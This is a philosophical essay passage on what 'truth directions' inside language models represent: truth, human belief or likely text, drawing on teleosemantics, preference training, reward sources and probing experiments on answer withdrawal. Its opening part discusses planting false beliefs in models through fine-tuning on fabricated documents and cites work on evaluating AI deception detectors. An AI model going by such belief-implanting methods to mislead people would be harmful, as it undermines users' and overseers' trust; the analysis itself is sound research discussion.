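One objection is that the model has not been misled. A bar magnet misleads a bacterium without altering it, so the bacterium's compass keeps the function that its ancestors' history gave it. But training on false documents alters the model's parameters by the same process that is supposed to give its states their functions. The score moved because this helped the model predict the new documents, so perhaps the state is doing what training now selects it to do.

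Dretske's kangaroo rat suggests a reply. If experimenters teach the rat to associate a harmless smell with rattlesnakes, the smell will wrongly set off its snake signal, but the signal will still mean that a snake is present. Likewise, false documents could make a model's state wrong without changing what it represents. This reply works if the state already represented truth before the model received the documents, but that is the point in dispute. The experiments are therefore consistent with the truth reading but don't support it.

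### When a moved score is an error

A more informative test would be whether the model later corrects the changed score as an error. Researchers could plant the claim about cakes and then give the model one of three reports. The table shows what should happen to the score of "Cakes bake best at 450°F" on each reading.

| Report | Truth reading | Belief reading | Continuation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
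| Tests favour 350°F, but bakers and cookbooks keep to 450°F | falls | stays | stays |
| Tests still favour 450°F, but bakers and cookbooks switch to 350°F | stays | falls | falls |
| Tests still favour 450°F and cookbooks still print it, but bakers now believe in 350°F | stays | falls | stays |

A change in the score wouldn't be enough, since the probe might just be responding to the text of each report. The model should also revise conclusions it drew from the claim, such as its estimate of the bakery's budget, and the change in the score should cause those revisions. An apology when challenged is weaker evidence, because post-training can teach a model to retract answers to be polite.

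The existing experiments don't settle this. The models fine-tuned on historical characters usually withdrew their false claims, but the scores of those claims had barely risen, so there was little in the models' internal state to correct. Slocum and colleagues warned the model that it had learned something false, but they didn't identify the claim or give evidence against it, and they judged the effect from the model's answers.

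It is also difficult to establish the first step, that the model believed the planted claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that checking this requires essentially the same methods as checking a belief in an unaltered model. In either case, the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Researchers know what the false documents asserted, but they still need independent evidence of what the model came to believe.

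## Models trained further on accuracy

Almost all the training described so far scores a model on how well it matches text, even when researchers made the text false on purpose. In post-training, a person or a program can instead judge whole answers, and the training procedure then makes the highly rated answers more likely. If the judges look for accuracy, a state that tracks the facts could help a model succeed in a way that patterns in text don't explain. Under the theories built for the frog, the state can have content beyond text only if it helps in this way.

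Further training on accuracy isn't needed to create a truth direction, because Pythia-6.9B developed one after being trained only to predict text. But it might change what an existing direction represents.

### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on accuracy can cause a model's inner states to be about the world. In the February 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they set two conditions for an inner state to be about something outside language. The state must have the right causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying information about it.

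They consider the first condition easy to meet because text comes from people who live in the world. A long chain of intermediaries is no obstacle, since people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. They rely mainly on post-training for the second condition.

Their example is a model that can already follow instructions. Judges compare its answers and choose the ones with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. Training then adjusts the parameters by a method called *direct preference optimisation*. If $y_w$ is the answer that a judge chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss is

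$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how closely it has to keep to its earlier behaviour. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the other. The bracket is then $\ln 4$, and the loss falls to $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$.

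States that help produce the chosen answers grow stronger. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these states persist because they carry information that matters for success, which depends on how the world is. Carrying that information becomes their function, so a state that leads to a false answer misrepresents the facts. The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this, just as the vervets' alarm call can mean "eagle" even when most calls are false. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects in which the training stressed accuracy.

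### The belief in between

The loss depends on which answer a judge chose, not on whether that answer was true. A judge who wrongly thinks we taste sweetness only at the tip of the tongue may choose the answer that repeats this. Doubling that answer's probability and halving the other's still lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) restates Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument and describes the model as learning to produce outputs "labelled as true". Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves write that the states help the model satisfy "human preferences for truthfulness".

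In 2026, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* drew a different conclusion from the same family of theories. It argues that the activations of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words appear together. It says fine-tuning then redirects the activations toward human beliefs, which people express in text and in their labels for a model's outputs. This amounts to the continuation reading before fine-tuning and the belief reading after it.

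The disagreement is the distality problem again. When training goes well, a fact causes a rater's belief, the belief causes the rater to choose an answer, and the choice changes the model's parameters. Papineau takes the content of an alarm call to be the circumstance in which the monkeys' response helps them survive. The corresponding circumstance for a model is the one in which its answer is rewarded. When raters supply the reward, an answer is rewarded if the rater believes it, whether or not it is true. A model that repeats a rater's mistake therefore gets the full reward, whereas a frog that catches a speck of dirt gets no food. In this respect the model is still like the alga, which can live on light from either the sun or a lamp.

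This reasoning may also undermine the belief reading, though. The reward depends on which button the rater presses, and a rater with the right belief may press the wrong one. If content is always the nearest link that guarantees success, the model's states represent button presses. A defender of the belief reading therefore needs a reason to choose the belief over both the button press and the truth. It isn't enough that raters usually press the button they mean to, because they also usually believe the truth, and the same argument would then favor truth over belief.

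If raters share their mistakes, training can favour a state that tracks their beliefs over one that tracks the truth. Suppose they judge 1,000 claims, and the model earns a point whenever its verdict matches the button they press. The raters are wrong about 50 claims, all of them popular misconceptions, and 2% of the time, at random, they press the button they didn't mean. A state that tracks the truth earns about 932 points, 931 on the claims the raters get right and 1 on a misconception where a rater presses the correct button by accident. A state that tracks what the raters believe earns 980. No state can reliably earn the last 20, because nothing in the claims indicates when a rater will press the unintended button, so training can't favour a state that tracks button presses over one that tracks beliefs.

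If each rater is instead wrong about a different 5% of the claims, and the model can't tell who is judging, it can't predict their false beliefs any better than their slips. Tracking the truth then scores 932 points, and no other strategy scores higher. Random errors gave correct solutions an advantage in Krestnikov's mathematical problems for much the same reason. This result removes the reason for preferring the belief reading, but it doesn't establish the truth reading, because most raters are now right about every claim and tracking what most of them believe would score the same.

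Part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion holds whether a model's states track truth or raters' opinions. They set out to show that these states can be about something outside language, and human beliefs are outside language. A state that tracked raters' opinions about uranium would therefore refute the view that models represent only text. That state might even be about uranium itself, but count as correct when informed people would accept the claim rather than when it is true.

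### Borrowed contact with the world

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) makes a broader objection. It accepts that training is a real form of selection, but questions what training selects for. A child learns what "hot" means partly by getting burnt, and a frog whose signal fails goes hungry itself. A rater only reads a piece of text, compares it with her own beliefs and returns a score, so the model's contact with the world comes through her.

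Cojocariu imagines settlers who go to Mars with a language model trained on Earth. The settlers' own language soon changes, because going outside now means entering a lethal near-vacuum and everything weighs less. The model may keep generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text by people who have lived on Mars. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world itself.

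The example shows that the model has no live connection to its surroundings, but a state can have a function without one. If the settlers also took a frog, and it snapped at drifting grains of red dust, its signal would be as out of date as the model's advice. We would still call each snap a mistake, because of what happened to the frog's ancestors on Earth. Similarly, what counts as a mistake for the model depends on its training on Earth. The raters there correctly believed that fresh air was outside, so we can't use the example to determine whether the training selected for the truth or for the raters' beliefs.

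Cojocariu's objection about the raters is stronger than his objection about the model's lack of a body. It applies wherever the raters share an error, and it would apply equally to a robot that people rewarded for its answers. But it applies only to rewards that depend on human raters, and a model can also be rewarded without anyone reading its answer.

### What else the raters reward

Raters seldom reward accuracy alone. Herrmann and Levinstein say that post-training aims for text that is "in some sense desirable". Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers define. He is discussing whole models, which people use somewhat as they use maps. He considers a view on which norms of appropriate use determine what a map represents, so a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist tries to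 navigate Brussels with it.

A company might appeal to such norms and argue that its model represents the facts because it is sold as a source of facts. That may be a fair description of the product, but it is weak evidence about what an inner direction represents, since training strengthens whatever earns the reward, even if that differs from what the company advertises.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the other usual aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, depend on the world too. Whether advice is helpful depends on what happens to the person who follows it. This supports their claim that the states are about more than text, but makes it less clear that any one of them represents truth. Suppose an answer earns one point for being true and one for having the requested format. A false answer in the right format then earns as much as a true answer in the wrong format. A single state that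 combines the two features predicts the reward as well as two separate states would.

This could explain why most of von Klinski and colleagues' probes failed the compliance test on Llama 3.3 70B, which has been post-trained. To show that the reward is responsible, researchers would have to repeat the test on the model as it was before post-training.

Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that, in later layers, the instruction-trained one relied more on the text's claims about a premise. If instruction training had simply moved the direction closer to the truth, we would expect it to rely less on those claims. A model that learns to follow instructions in a text may also learn to accept the claims in it.

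### What stands between the fact and the reward

The next table compares sources of reward by how much human belief can affect the score. The last column shows which of truth, belief and likely text the reward can favour when they disagree.

| Source of reward | What the score depends on | Where human belief enters | Reading it can favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | the rater's judgement of the answer | in every judgement | belief |
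| Learned reward model | the text of the question and the answer | in the judgements it learned from | belief or continuation |
| Checking against documents | what the documents state | in most of the documents | belief |
| Unit tests | what a program does on chosen inputs | in the choice of inputs and expected results | truth, for those inputs |
| Proof checker | whether each step follows the rules | in translating the question | truth or continuation |
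| Forecasts scored later | what happened | in recording the outcome | truth |

Raters can't read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to replace them. Ruyant explains that its function is to predict how a person would evaluate a text. This adds another kind of predictable error. If raters happened to prefer true answers that also sounded confident, the reward model may score confident answers highly even when no rater would accept them.

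The reward model's score also depends only on words. If Poland moved its capital tomorrow, "Warsaw" would get the same score as before until someone retrained the reward model. The reward may still select for more than a property of text, because developers often build the reward model from a language model, which may have a truth direction of its own. It is then also unclear whether the reward model's scores track truth, writers' beliefs or likely text.

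A program can instead look up each claim in an encyclopedia or news articles. If all the sources share an error, the program rewards the model for repeating it and not for correcting it, so this method favours what reliable writers assert. Some sources, such as the log of an automatic weather station, aren't shaped by anyone's opinion. A reward based on such logs would favour the truth about the weather, even if everyone nearby remembered the day differently.

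Developers make a similar choice before post-training when they filter the training text. Hofweber and colleagues allow that truth might become the standard for a model's states if someone selected the text because it was true. Ruyant describes automatic filters that keep pages resembling trusted sources such as Wikipedia. These filters probably raise the share of true statements, but they can also keep a well-written hoax that resembles Wikipedia, so they don't meet Hofweber and colleagues' condition.

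Code allows a more direct check. A *unit test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a program has to identify leap years, and the tests try 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every fourth year passes all three, and so does one that correctly makes an exception for 1900. Programs are rewarded for being right about the tested years, which is another form of the disjunction problem. People can also make mistakes in the expected results. If the tester thinks 1900 was a leap year and adds it to the tests, the program with the mistake passes and the correct one fails. Still, nobody has to judge the program itself, because its output comes from running it.

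A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs, a model can't earn a reward for a false belief, even one that every mathematician shares. People are involved only in translating the question into formal language, where they can make mistakes.

But the checker examines only the symbols of the proof. A defender of the continuation reading can therefore say that the reward depends on whether a valid proof of the statement can be written, which is a fact about text. This seems harmless in mathematics, because if the axioms are true, every statement with a valid proof is true, and the truth reading and the continuation reading agree on every answer that could earn a reward. We had the same difficulty distinguishing the Othello board from the set of legal continuations. The difference between the readings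 would matter a great deal for facts about floods or medicines, which no proof checker can settle.

### Scoring by what happens

Forecasts can cover such facts. The model gives a probability $p$ that something will happen, and after the event it receives the penalty $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose specialists give each of 100 rivers a 40% chance of flooding next spring, and 70 of them flood. A model that repeats the specialists' forecast has an average penalty of

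$$0.7 \times 0.6^2 + 0.3 \times 0.4^2 = 0.30.$$

A model that gives each river a 70% chance has an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible when every river gets the same figure. The second model earns a higher reward, although every specialist disagreed with it. Human raters could not have rewarded it in advance unless they already knew better than the specialists.

The choice of questions matters because a model that tracks investors' beliefs will do well at predicting next month's share prices, which depend largely on what people are willing to pay. A river level is a better subject because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. People still have to measure it, and a faulty gauge could reward a false forecast, but the fault would be unrelated to the specialists' opinions, so it wouldn't favour the belief reading.

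The outcomes also have to affect the model's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so they argue that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. The same reasoning applies to a model that is given daily news but no scores for its forecasts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer systems such as RT-2 are different, because training tied their inner states to actions that achieve goals in the physical world.

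To test whether the reward changes what the truth direction tracks, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same 2,000 questions, including 600 that most specialists got wrong. The questions would cover floods, medical trials and laboratory experiments. The researchers would reward one copy for matching the outcome and the other for matching the specialists. In each copy, they would then apply a probe for everyday facts to new questions that specialists got wrong.

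If the reward affects what the direction tracks, probes should classify the actual results as true more often in the copy rewarded based on outcomes, and the specialists' expectations as true more often in the other copy. If the copies give different answers but their probes give the same scores, the reward has probably changed the model's answers without changing the direction.

However, the first copy may simply have learned more about floods. To check this, researchers could fit a separate probe in each copy directly to the outcomes. If both copies contain the information, but it lies along the truth direction only in the copy rewarded according to outcomes, the truth reading would explain the result and a difference in knowledge wouldn't. So far, no experiment with human labels has given the truth reading that kind of support.

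### Old functions and new ones

If training on accuracy gives the direction a new function, this may replace the function it acquired from text prediction or be added to it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* describes fine-tuning as redirecting what a state represents, which suggests replacement. But common methods of post-training deliberately keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from that behaviour, the best possible odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are

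$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ now sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave a popular myth a probability of 0.8 and the correct answer 0.2. If the correct answer earns a reward of 1, the myth earns nothing and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds for the correct answer rise from 1 to 4 to about 1.85 to 1. Its probability is then 0.65. If the two answers had started the other way round, it would be 0.97.

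The final odds therefore depend on both the original text and the reward, and both help to explain the model's states. A state can have two functions, just as a bird's feathers keep it warm and help it fly, and the two can conflict. In the collection where the textbooks repeat the misconception about the tongue, a state that puts the misconception on the true side does what text prediction favoured but fails to do what a reward for true answers favoured. A chatbot still has to predict plausible words in every sentence, so giving priority to the more recent function seems less reasonable here than it would for an organ that has stopped doing its old job.

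Models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this kind of learning may give a model's states a temporary function, which can depend on the world if the task does. A direction's content would then be even less stable, and the same direction might represent truth in one conversation and agreement with a character in the next. A probe fitted once and used everywhere would be unreliable even if it had found the right direction.

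### From programs to history

Unit tests and proof checkers work only for code and mathematics, and forecasts need an outcome that wasn't known in advance. For many claims that people would like to check with a truth probe, such as claims about history, rewards will still come from raters and documents. A function learned in one subject would help with the others only if it generalized to them.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe fitted only to equations also worked well on statements about cities, which is some evidence that different subjects share a direction. If unit tests have made this direction accurate for code, it might now represent "true" in every subject, or it might represent "true" for code and "accepted by informed writers" for history. No reward has ever distinguished these two possibilities. Schulte prefers the content that is least like a list, which here is plain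 "true". But Garson objects that Schulte added that condition to get the right answer, and the objection seems to apply equally here.

An effect on other subjects also doesn't show that training gave the model's states a function concerning those subjects. The benefit of Joshi and colleagues' truthful training carried over to unrelated questions. But training on bad medical advice also raised the truth scores of historical denials, which is not a good reason to think it gave the model's states a function concerning history. Both effects may have been by-products.

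The function would extend to history only if getting history right helped earn the reward. This happens in rare cases. For example, a program that converts old British dates will fail its tests if it doesn't allow for the eleven days Britain dropped in 1752. Even then, whoever writes the tests probably takes the expected dates from a reference book.

The theories of content disagree about the remaining cases. On Neander's theory, content depends on the producer. The parts of the model that put a working program on the true side may not be the parts that put a statement about Napoleon there, and a reward for working programs strengthens only the parts that helped to earn it. The two states could then have different kinds of content despite lying along the same direction. On Millikan's theory, the consumer matters more. If the same later layers respond alike to everything on the true side,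 and a reward for working programs shaped that response, the states about history might have the same standard of correctness as the states about code. If the later layers handle code and history separately, Millikan's theory gives no reason to extend the function from code to history.

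## What the rest of the network does with the direction

On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the parts of the system that respond to it. In the small transformer, the part that responds is normalisation, which spreads out the model's probabilities after a mismatch. In a large model, a response is easier to study when it appears in the text, such as when the model gives an answer and then takes it back.

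### Taking back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied this behaviour in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. Some questions set two conditions, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and others named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child. Yang and Jia collected the models' wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept an answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately about that person, so each model had the information it needed to notice the mistake. They then placed the answer after the original question, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue.

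The models rarely withdrew these answers. On the questions with two conditions, Llama withdrew 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo 13% and Qwen 11%. On the questions about celebrities, they withdrew 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. A larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, withdrew 53% on the questions with two conditions.

To find out why, Yang and Jia fitted truth probes to 2,400 answers to general-knowledge and science questions, half of them right, and applied the probes to the new answers. The probes were not good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were better at predicting which answers the model would withdraw, especially from the middle layers on. Wrong answers that a model kept tended to lie further toward the true side than those it withdrew. Yang and Jia call this the model's "belief", meaning its own judgement at that moment, not what human writers believe.

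The models may have contained better information than this direction shows. A separate probe, fitted to Llama's own right and wrong answers, classified 82% of such answers correctly. However, some of the right answers came from a database because the model had produced too few, and the probe may have picked up the difference in source.

These mistakes are compatible with the truth reading, which allows the state to be wrong. Under the simplest continuation reading, the state might be correct, since the model produced the wrong answers itself and they were fairly likely text. If so, the model should be least likely to withdraw the answers it gives most readily. Yang and Jia sampled five answers to each question and found that how often an answer came up predicted withdrawal with a score of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. Five samples give a crude measure of likelihood, but the result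 suggests that the direction carries something other than likelihood.

Yang and Jia also tested whether the state causes the withdrawal by pushing the activation at the last token of the new answer toward true or false, along a direction found by subtracting averages. The table shows what Llama did with 601 wrong and 601 right answers to the questions with two conditions. The counts follow from the published rates. The last three rows are for a version they trained further.

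| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 155 | 17 |
| Original, pushed toward false | 557 | 523 |
| Original, pushed toward true | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 508 | 142 |
| Fine-tuned, pushed toward false | 601 | 598 |
| Fine-tuned, pushed toward true | 171 | 16 |

Pushing the original model toward false made it withdraw 87% of its right answers too. Later processing therefore responds to the state whether or not the answer is wrong, much as a frog might snap at nothing if an electrode set off the signal that makes it snap.

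The state affects withdrawal in at least two ways. Llama ended its reply straight after the answer 74% of the time without a push, but almost never with a push toward false. Instead, it often went on to mention details such as the person's birthplace, which can expose the mistake. Yang and Jia then added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. Llama withdrew 57% of its wrong answers without a push and 97% with one. Copying the pushed model's pattern of attention into an unpushed model raised the withdrawal rate only from 57% to 59%, but copying the information that attention draws from the answer's last token raised it to 98%. The later steps seem to respond mainly to what the model has stored at the answer.

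Evidence from mathematics is weaker. Yang and Jia took 188 solutions in which Llama had made a mistake and changed its activations around the first wrong token. Pushing the activations toward false led to the right final answer in 71 cases, compared with 33 when pushing them toward true. Some of the improvement may come simply from disturbing a calculation that had gone wrong.

### What withdrawal would have to be for

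For Millikan's rule to apply, withdrawal would need a job, as the frog's snapping has, and the pushes don't reveal what that job is.

A model may learn to withdraw answers by predicting text. Writers usually delete a mistake when they notice it, so published text seldom contains a wrong answer followed by its withdrawal. Suppose a withdrawal follows 5 in every 1,000 false answers, and nothing indicates which 5. A model that recognises all 1,000 as false still gets the lowest loss by giving a withdrawal a probability of 0.005 after each one. When a speaker does withdraw an answer, in an interview transcript for example, it is because they have come to think it is wrong. People also take back right answers by mistake, and predicting those withdrawals lowers the loss just as much. If models learn withdrawal this way, that would favour the belief reading, or the continuation reading if the state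 only has to anticipate that a correction comes next.

If the model learned to withdraw answers in post-training, the function of withdrawal depends on the source of the reward, as is true of accuracy in general. A reward based on measured outcomes would reinforce withdrawal because it removed false answers, which would support the truth reading. Raters would reward the model for withdrawing whatever they think is wrong. They might also reward an admission of error because it sounds honest, even when the first answer was right.

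The effect of wording suggests that removing false answers is not the only function involved. When Yang and Jia began the questions with "Can you name", Llama withdrew 46% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. When they added "Just name one", it withdrew only 6%. The facts were the same, but further comment is out of place when a question asks for just one name. A defender of the truth reading can reply that two functions may compete without changing what either is for, as when a frightened frog ignores a fly it would otherwise snap at.

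We know what the extra training favoured in the fine-tuned model, because Yang and Jia trained Llama on 1,934 answers, adding "is the correct answer" to the right ones and "is not the correct answer" to the wrong ones. After this training, the model withdrew 85% of its wrong answers, and the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. The old direction still controlled withdrawal. Yang and Jia conclude that the training made the model's beliefs more accurate and kept the existing link between belief and withdrawal.

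But this training could not favour truth over the other things the direction might represent. The labels came from Wikidata, and Yang and Jia kept only answers on which the model's replies to separate questions matched the label. The fact, the database entry and the model's stored knowledge therefore coincided in every example. The training also scored the model on predicting the added words, so a state that predicted "is not" would have lowered the loss too. To favour truth over the database, some labels would have to come from better records, such as birth certificates, in cases where those records differ from Wikidata.

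### Abstaining, expressing confidence and looking things up

A model can also respond to doubt by declining to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3,$$

so it should abstain when $p$ is below 0.75. If measured facts determine the score, abstaining helps when the answer would have been wrong, and a state that controls it has a job that depends on truth. If the model learned to abstain by imitating people, it succeeds when a typical writer would say "I don't know". The two histories favour different behaviour when someone asks for the population of a small town. Few writers know the figure, but a model may have memorised it.

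A model can also learn to express confidence either by imitating people's wording or by losing points whenever it is confident and wrong. People say without hesitation that bats are blind, so training on their wording rewards a model for sounding certain of this false claim, while the second kind of training penalizes it.

Looking something up also depends on whether the source can help. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0, and a search loses 0.1 points but finds the right answer 95% of the time. Searching then scores 0.85 on average, so the model should search when $p$ is below 0.85. If the encyclopedia repeats the misconception about bats, searching doesn't help, even though the model's answer is false. The model also often searches before it has drafted an answer, for instance when the question is about today's weather. The truth direction then has no statement to classify,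 so this behaviour is informative only when the model drafts an answer first.

The false end of the direction should prompt some of these behaviours but not others. A model that has just written "Paris is in Australia" should withdraw it, but it has no reason to abstain or search when asked whether the sentence is true. Abstaining and searching suit statements near the middle of the direction. Yang and Jia also distinguish between regarding an answer as wrong and being unsure of it.

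### When training changes the readout

In Yang and Jia's experiment, training changed the state but largely kept the response to it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found cases closer to the opposite. The main property he studied was authorship (whether a person or an AI had written a German text), rather than truth. He compared six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training. The formula $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, converts his measure of sensitivity, $d'$, to the scale on which 0.5 is guessing.

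On that scale, the typical probe scored 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper articles and over 0.99 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to guessing or worse, and post-training lowered their sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. Yet probes fitted to the activations of the texts worked almost equally well before and after post-training. In two models, Laubrock also swapped activations between the original and post-trained versions. From about the middle layers on, swapping the text's activations made almost no difference, but swapping the activations of the question and answer prompt that followed it transferred much or all of the change.

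Unlike the evidence for truth, the evidence for authorship is in the text itself, mostly in word choice and style. Laubrock therefore also used Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Before post-training, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six models. But OLMo 2's answers scored only 0.71, and those of Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 0.27, meaning they mostly ranked false statements above true ones. After fine-tuning, both models scored 0.99 or higher.

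Fine-tuning seems to have mainly changed how Apertus uses its representation of a statement, not the representation itself. Laubrock put the statement before the question and gave the original Apertus activations from the fine-tuned version. The activations for the statement didn't improve its answers at any layer, but those from after the statement repaired them completely from layer 12 on. In OLMo 2, the statement's activations alone produced 75% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model represented the statement.

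Apertus is therefore the better test case for the theories of content. The layers that process the statement are the producer, and the processing that turns the result into "True" or "False" is the consumer. On Neander's theory, the activation's content should stay the same, because the producer still responds to what it responded to before. On Millikan's theory, the content can change when the consumer does. If the old consumer only predicted text and the new one is rewarded for correct answers, the same activation might have represented what usually follows such a statement and now represent that the statement is true.

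Millikan's theory doesn't automatically give this result, though, because it requires the producer and the consumer to have evolved or learned to work together. If a wolf learns to find beavers by the slap of their tails, the slap still means danger, because beavers don't slap to help wolves. The new readout in Apertus may be like the wolf if fine-tuning did nothing to shape the producer. OLMo 2, in which both parts changed, would then be the stronger candidate for new content.

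One reply is that selection can preserve a trait without changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories by Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith under which recent selection determines a trait's function, so that a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. This selection can work by removing harmful mutations as they arise. Fine-tuning might similarly have preserved the producer by reversing any change that made the answers worse. Researchers would have to examine the updates during fine-tuning to find out, because comparing the model before and after shows only that the producer stayed much the same.

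The theories also differ on where a mistake occurs. Laubrock fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgements about who had written news articles. The model then scored above 0.99 on new articles of the same kind, but only 0.34 on chat messages. Fine-tuning had hardly changed its representation of the texts. Its answers about individual messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the output of a probe fitted to news articles in the original model, and that probe also tended to classify the chat messages the wrong way round. On Neander's theory, the state may correctly register features of style, and the mistake occurs when the consumer treats them as signs of AI authorship. On Millikan's, if the news training gave the state the content "an AI wrote this", the state itself misrepresents many of the chat messages.

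A truth direction could fail in the same way. If a model learned during training to use the direction only for questions about cities, it might use it incorrectly for questions about history, even though a probe still classified the historical statements correctly.

### Eight groups of statements

The experiments on retraction and readout show that later processing matters, but none of them varied truth, belief and likelihood independently. A stricter test would use all eight combinations of the three, with perhaps 50 statements in each. Researchers would measure belief with a survey and likelihood with a model of ordinary text. They would fit the probe to everyday facts and then apply it unchanged to these statements, because a probe fitted to all eight groups could predict truth by combining other features. The scores in the table are invented.

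| Example | True | Widely believed | Likely text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| "Paris is not in Australia." | yes | yes | no | 0.8 |
| "Bats are not blind." | yes | no | yes | 0.5 |
| "Bats do not lack the power of sight." | yes | no | no | 0.4 |
| "Bats are blind." | no | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| "Bats do not have the power of sight." | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
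| "The Earth is flat." | no | no | yes | 0.2 |
| "Paris is in Australia." | no | no | no | 0.1 |

("Bats are not blind" counts as likely text because people write it to correct the myth, and "The Earth is flat" because people quote it in order to reject it.)

If the truth reading is right, statements with "yes" in the first column should fall on the true side. If the belief reading is right, it should be those with "yes" in the second column, and if the simplest continuation reading is right, those with "yes" in the third. The invented scores don't fit any of these readings exactly. True statements average 0.65 and false ones 0.35, a difference of 0.30. Widely believed statements average 0.40 more than the others, and likely ones only 0.10 more. A direction with these scores would depend most on belief, but also separately on truth.

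The next table shows what the model should do with the same statements if its behaviour depends on the direction.

| Behaviour | Truth reading | Belief reading | Continuation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a statement it has just made | if it is false | if few people believe it | if it is unlikely text |
| Expresses confidence in a statement | if it is true | if most people believe it | if it is likely text |
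| Abstains when asked whether it is true | if the evidence is balanced | if people are divided | if the statement and its denial are equally likely text |
| Looks it up | if the evidence is balanced and a source could help | if people are divided and a source could help | if both are equally likely and a source could help |

These predictions depend on the model having good information about the relevant property. They may also fail because something other than the direction controls the behaviour. Suppose the direction follows truth but the model withdraws statements that few people believe. Researchers could test for this by giving every statement the same position along the direction. If the model still withdrew mostly unpopular statements, another state would be responsible, and the withdrawals would be little evidence of what the direction represents.

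The test needs changes to address the more serious alternative interpretations. To distinguish truth from the beliefs of informed writers, it would have to replace "widely believed" with "accepted by specialists" and include experimental results that surprised specialists. For the version of the continuation reading that concerns later text, the third property would be how accurate the text after such a statement usually is.

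### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the history

Even a perfect result would not show what the direction was selected for. Two training runs could start from the same parameters and use the same questions in the same order, but one rewards the model for withdrawing answers that measurements contradict, and the other for withdrawing answers that raters reject. If the raters happen to be right every time, the rewards are identical, so the runs produce identical models that behave alike on all eight groups. But measurements explain the rewards in the first run, while people's beliefs explain them in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of teleosemantics tend to accept that exact physical replicas can differ in what their states represent.

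A model's behaviour can also be misleading in more ordinary cases. The model may succeed on a group of statements as a by-product of other training, and it may fail only because it lacks the information.

The training record would have to show, for each withdrawal that raised the reward or lowered the loss, whether the answer was false, whether people rejected it and whether a correction was likely text. Suppose a run contains 10,000 such withdrawals. The answer was both false and widely rejected in 9,900 of them, false but widely believed in 90, and true but widely rejected in 10. Falsehood fits 9,990 of these successes and popular rejection fits 9,910, so the evidence favors truth over popular opinion by 80 cases. The record would also have to include withdrawals that lowered the reward or raised the loss, because a state that prompts the model to withdraw every answer would fit all 10,000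 successes.

Unlike counting successes, retraining can show which cases shaped the model. Researchers could replace the 90 withdrawals of popular falsehoods with 90 ordinary cases and run the training again. If the new model didn't withdraw popular falsehoods, the removed cases would help to explain why the first one did.

Laubrock did something similar for authorship, giving the same news articles correct labels, random labels or labels based on how formal they were. Only the correct labels produced accurate answers about news. He also searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. These counts fit the improvement on negated statements, but they don't show that the true-or-false requests caused it, or whether the answers to those requests followed the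 facts or someone's beliefs.

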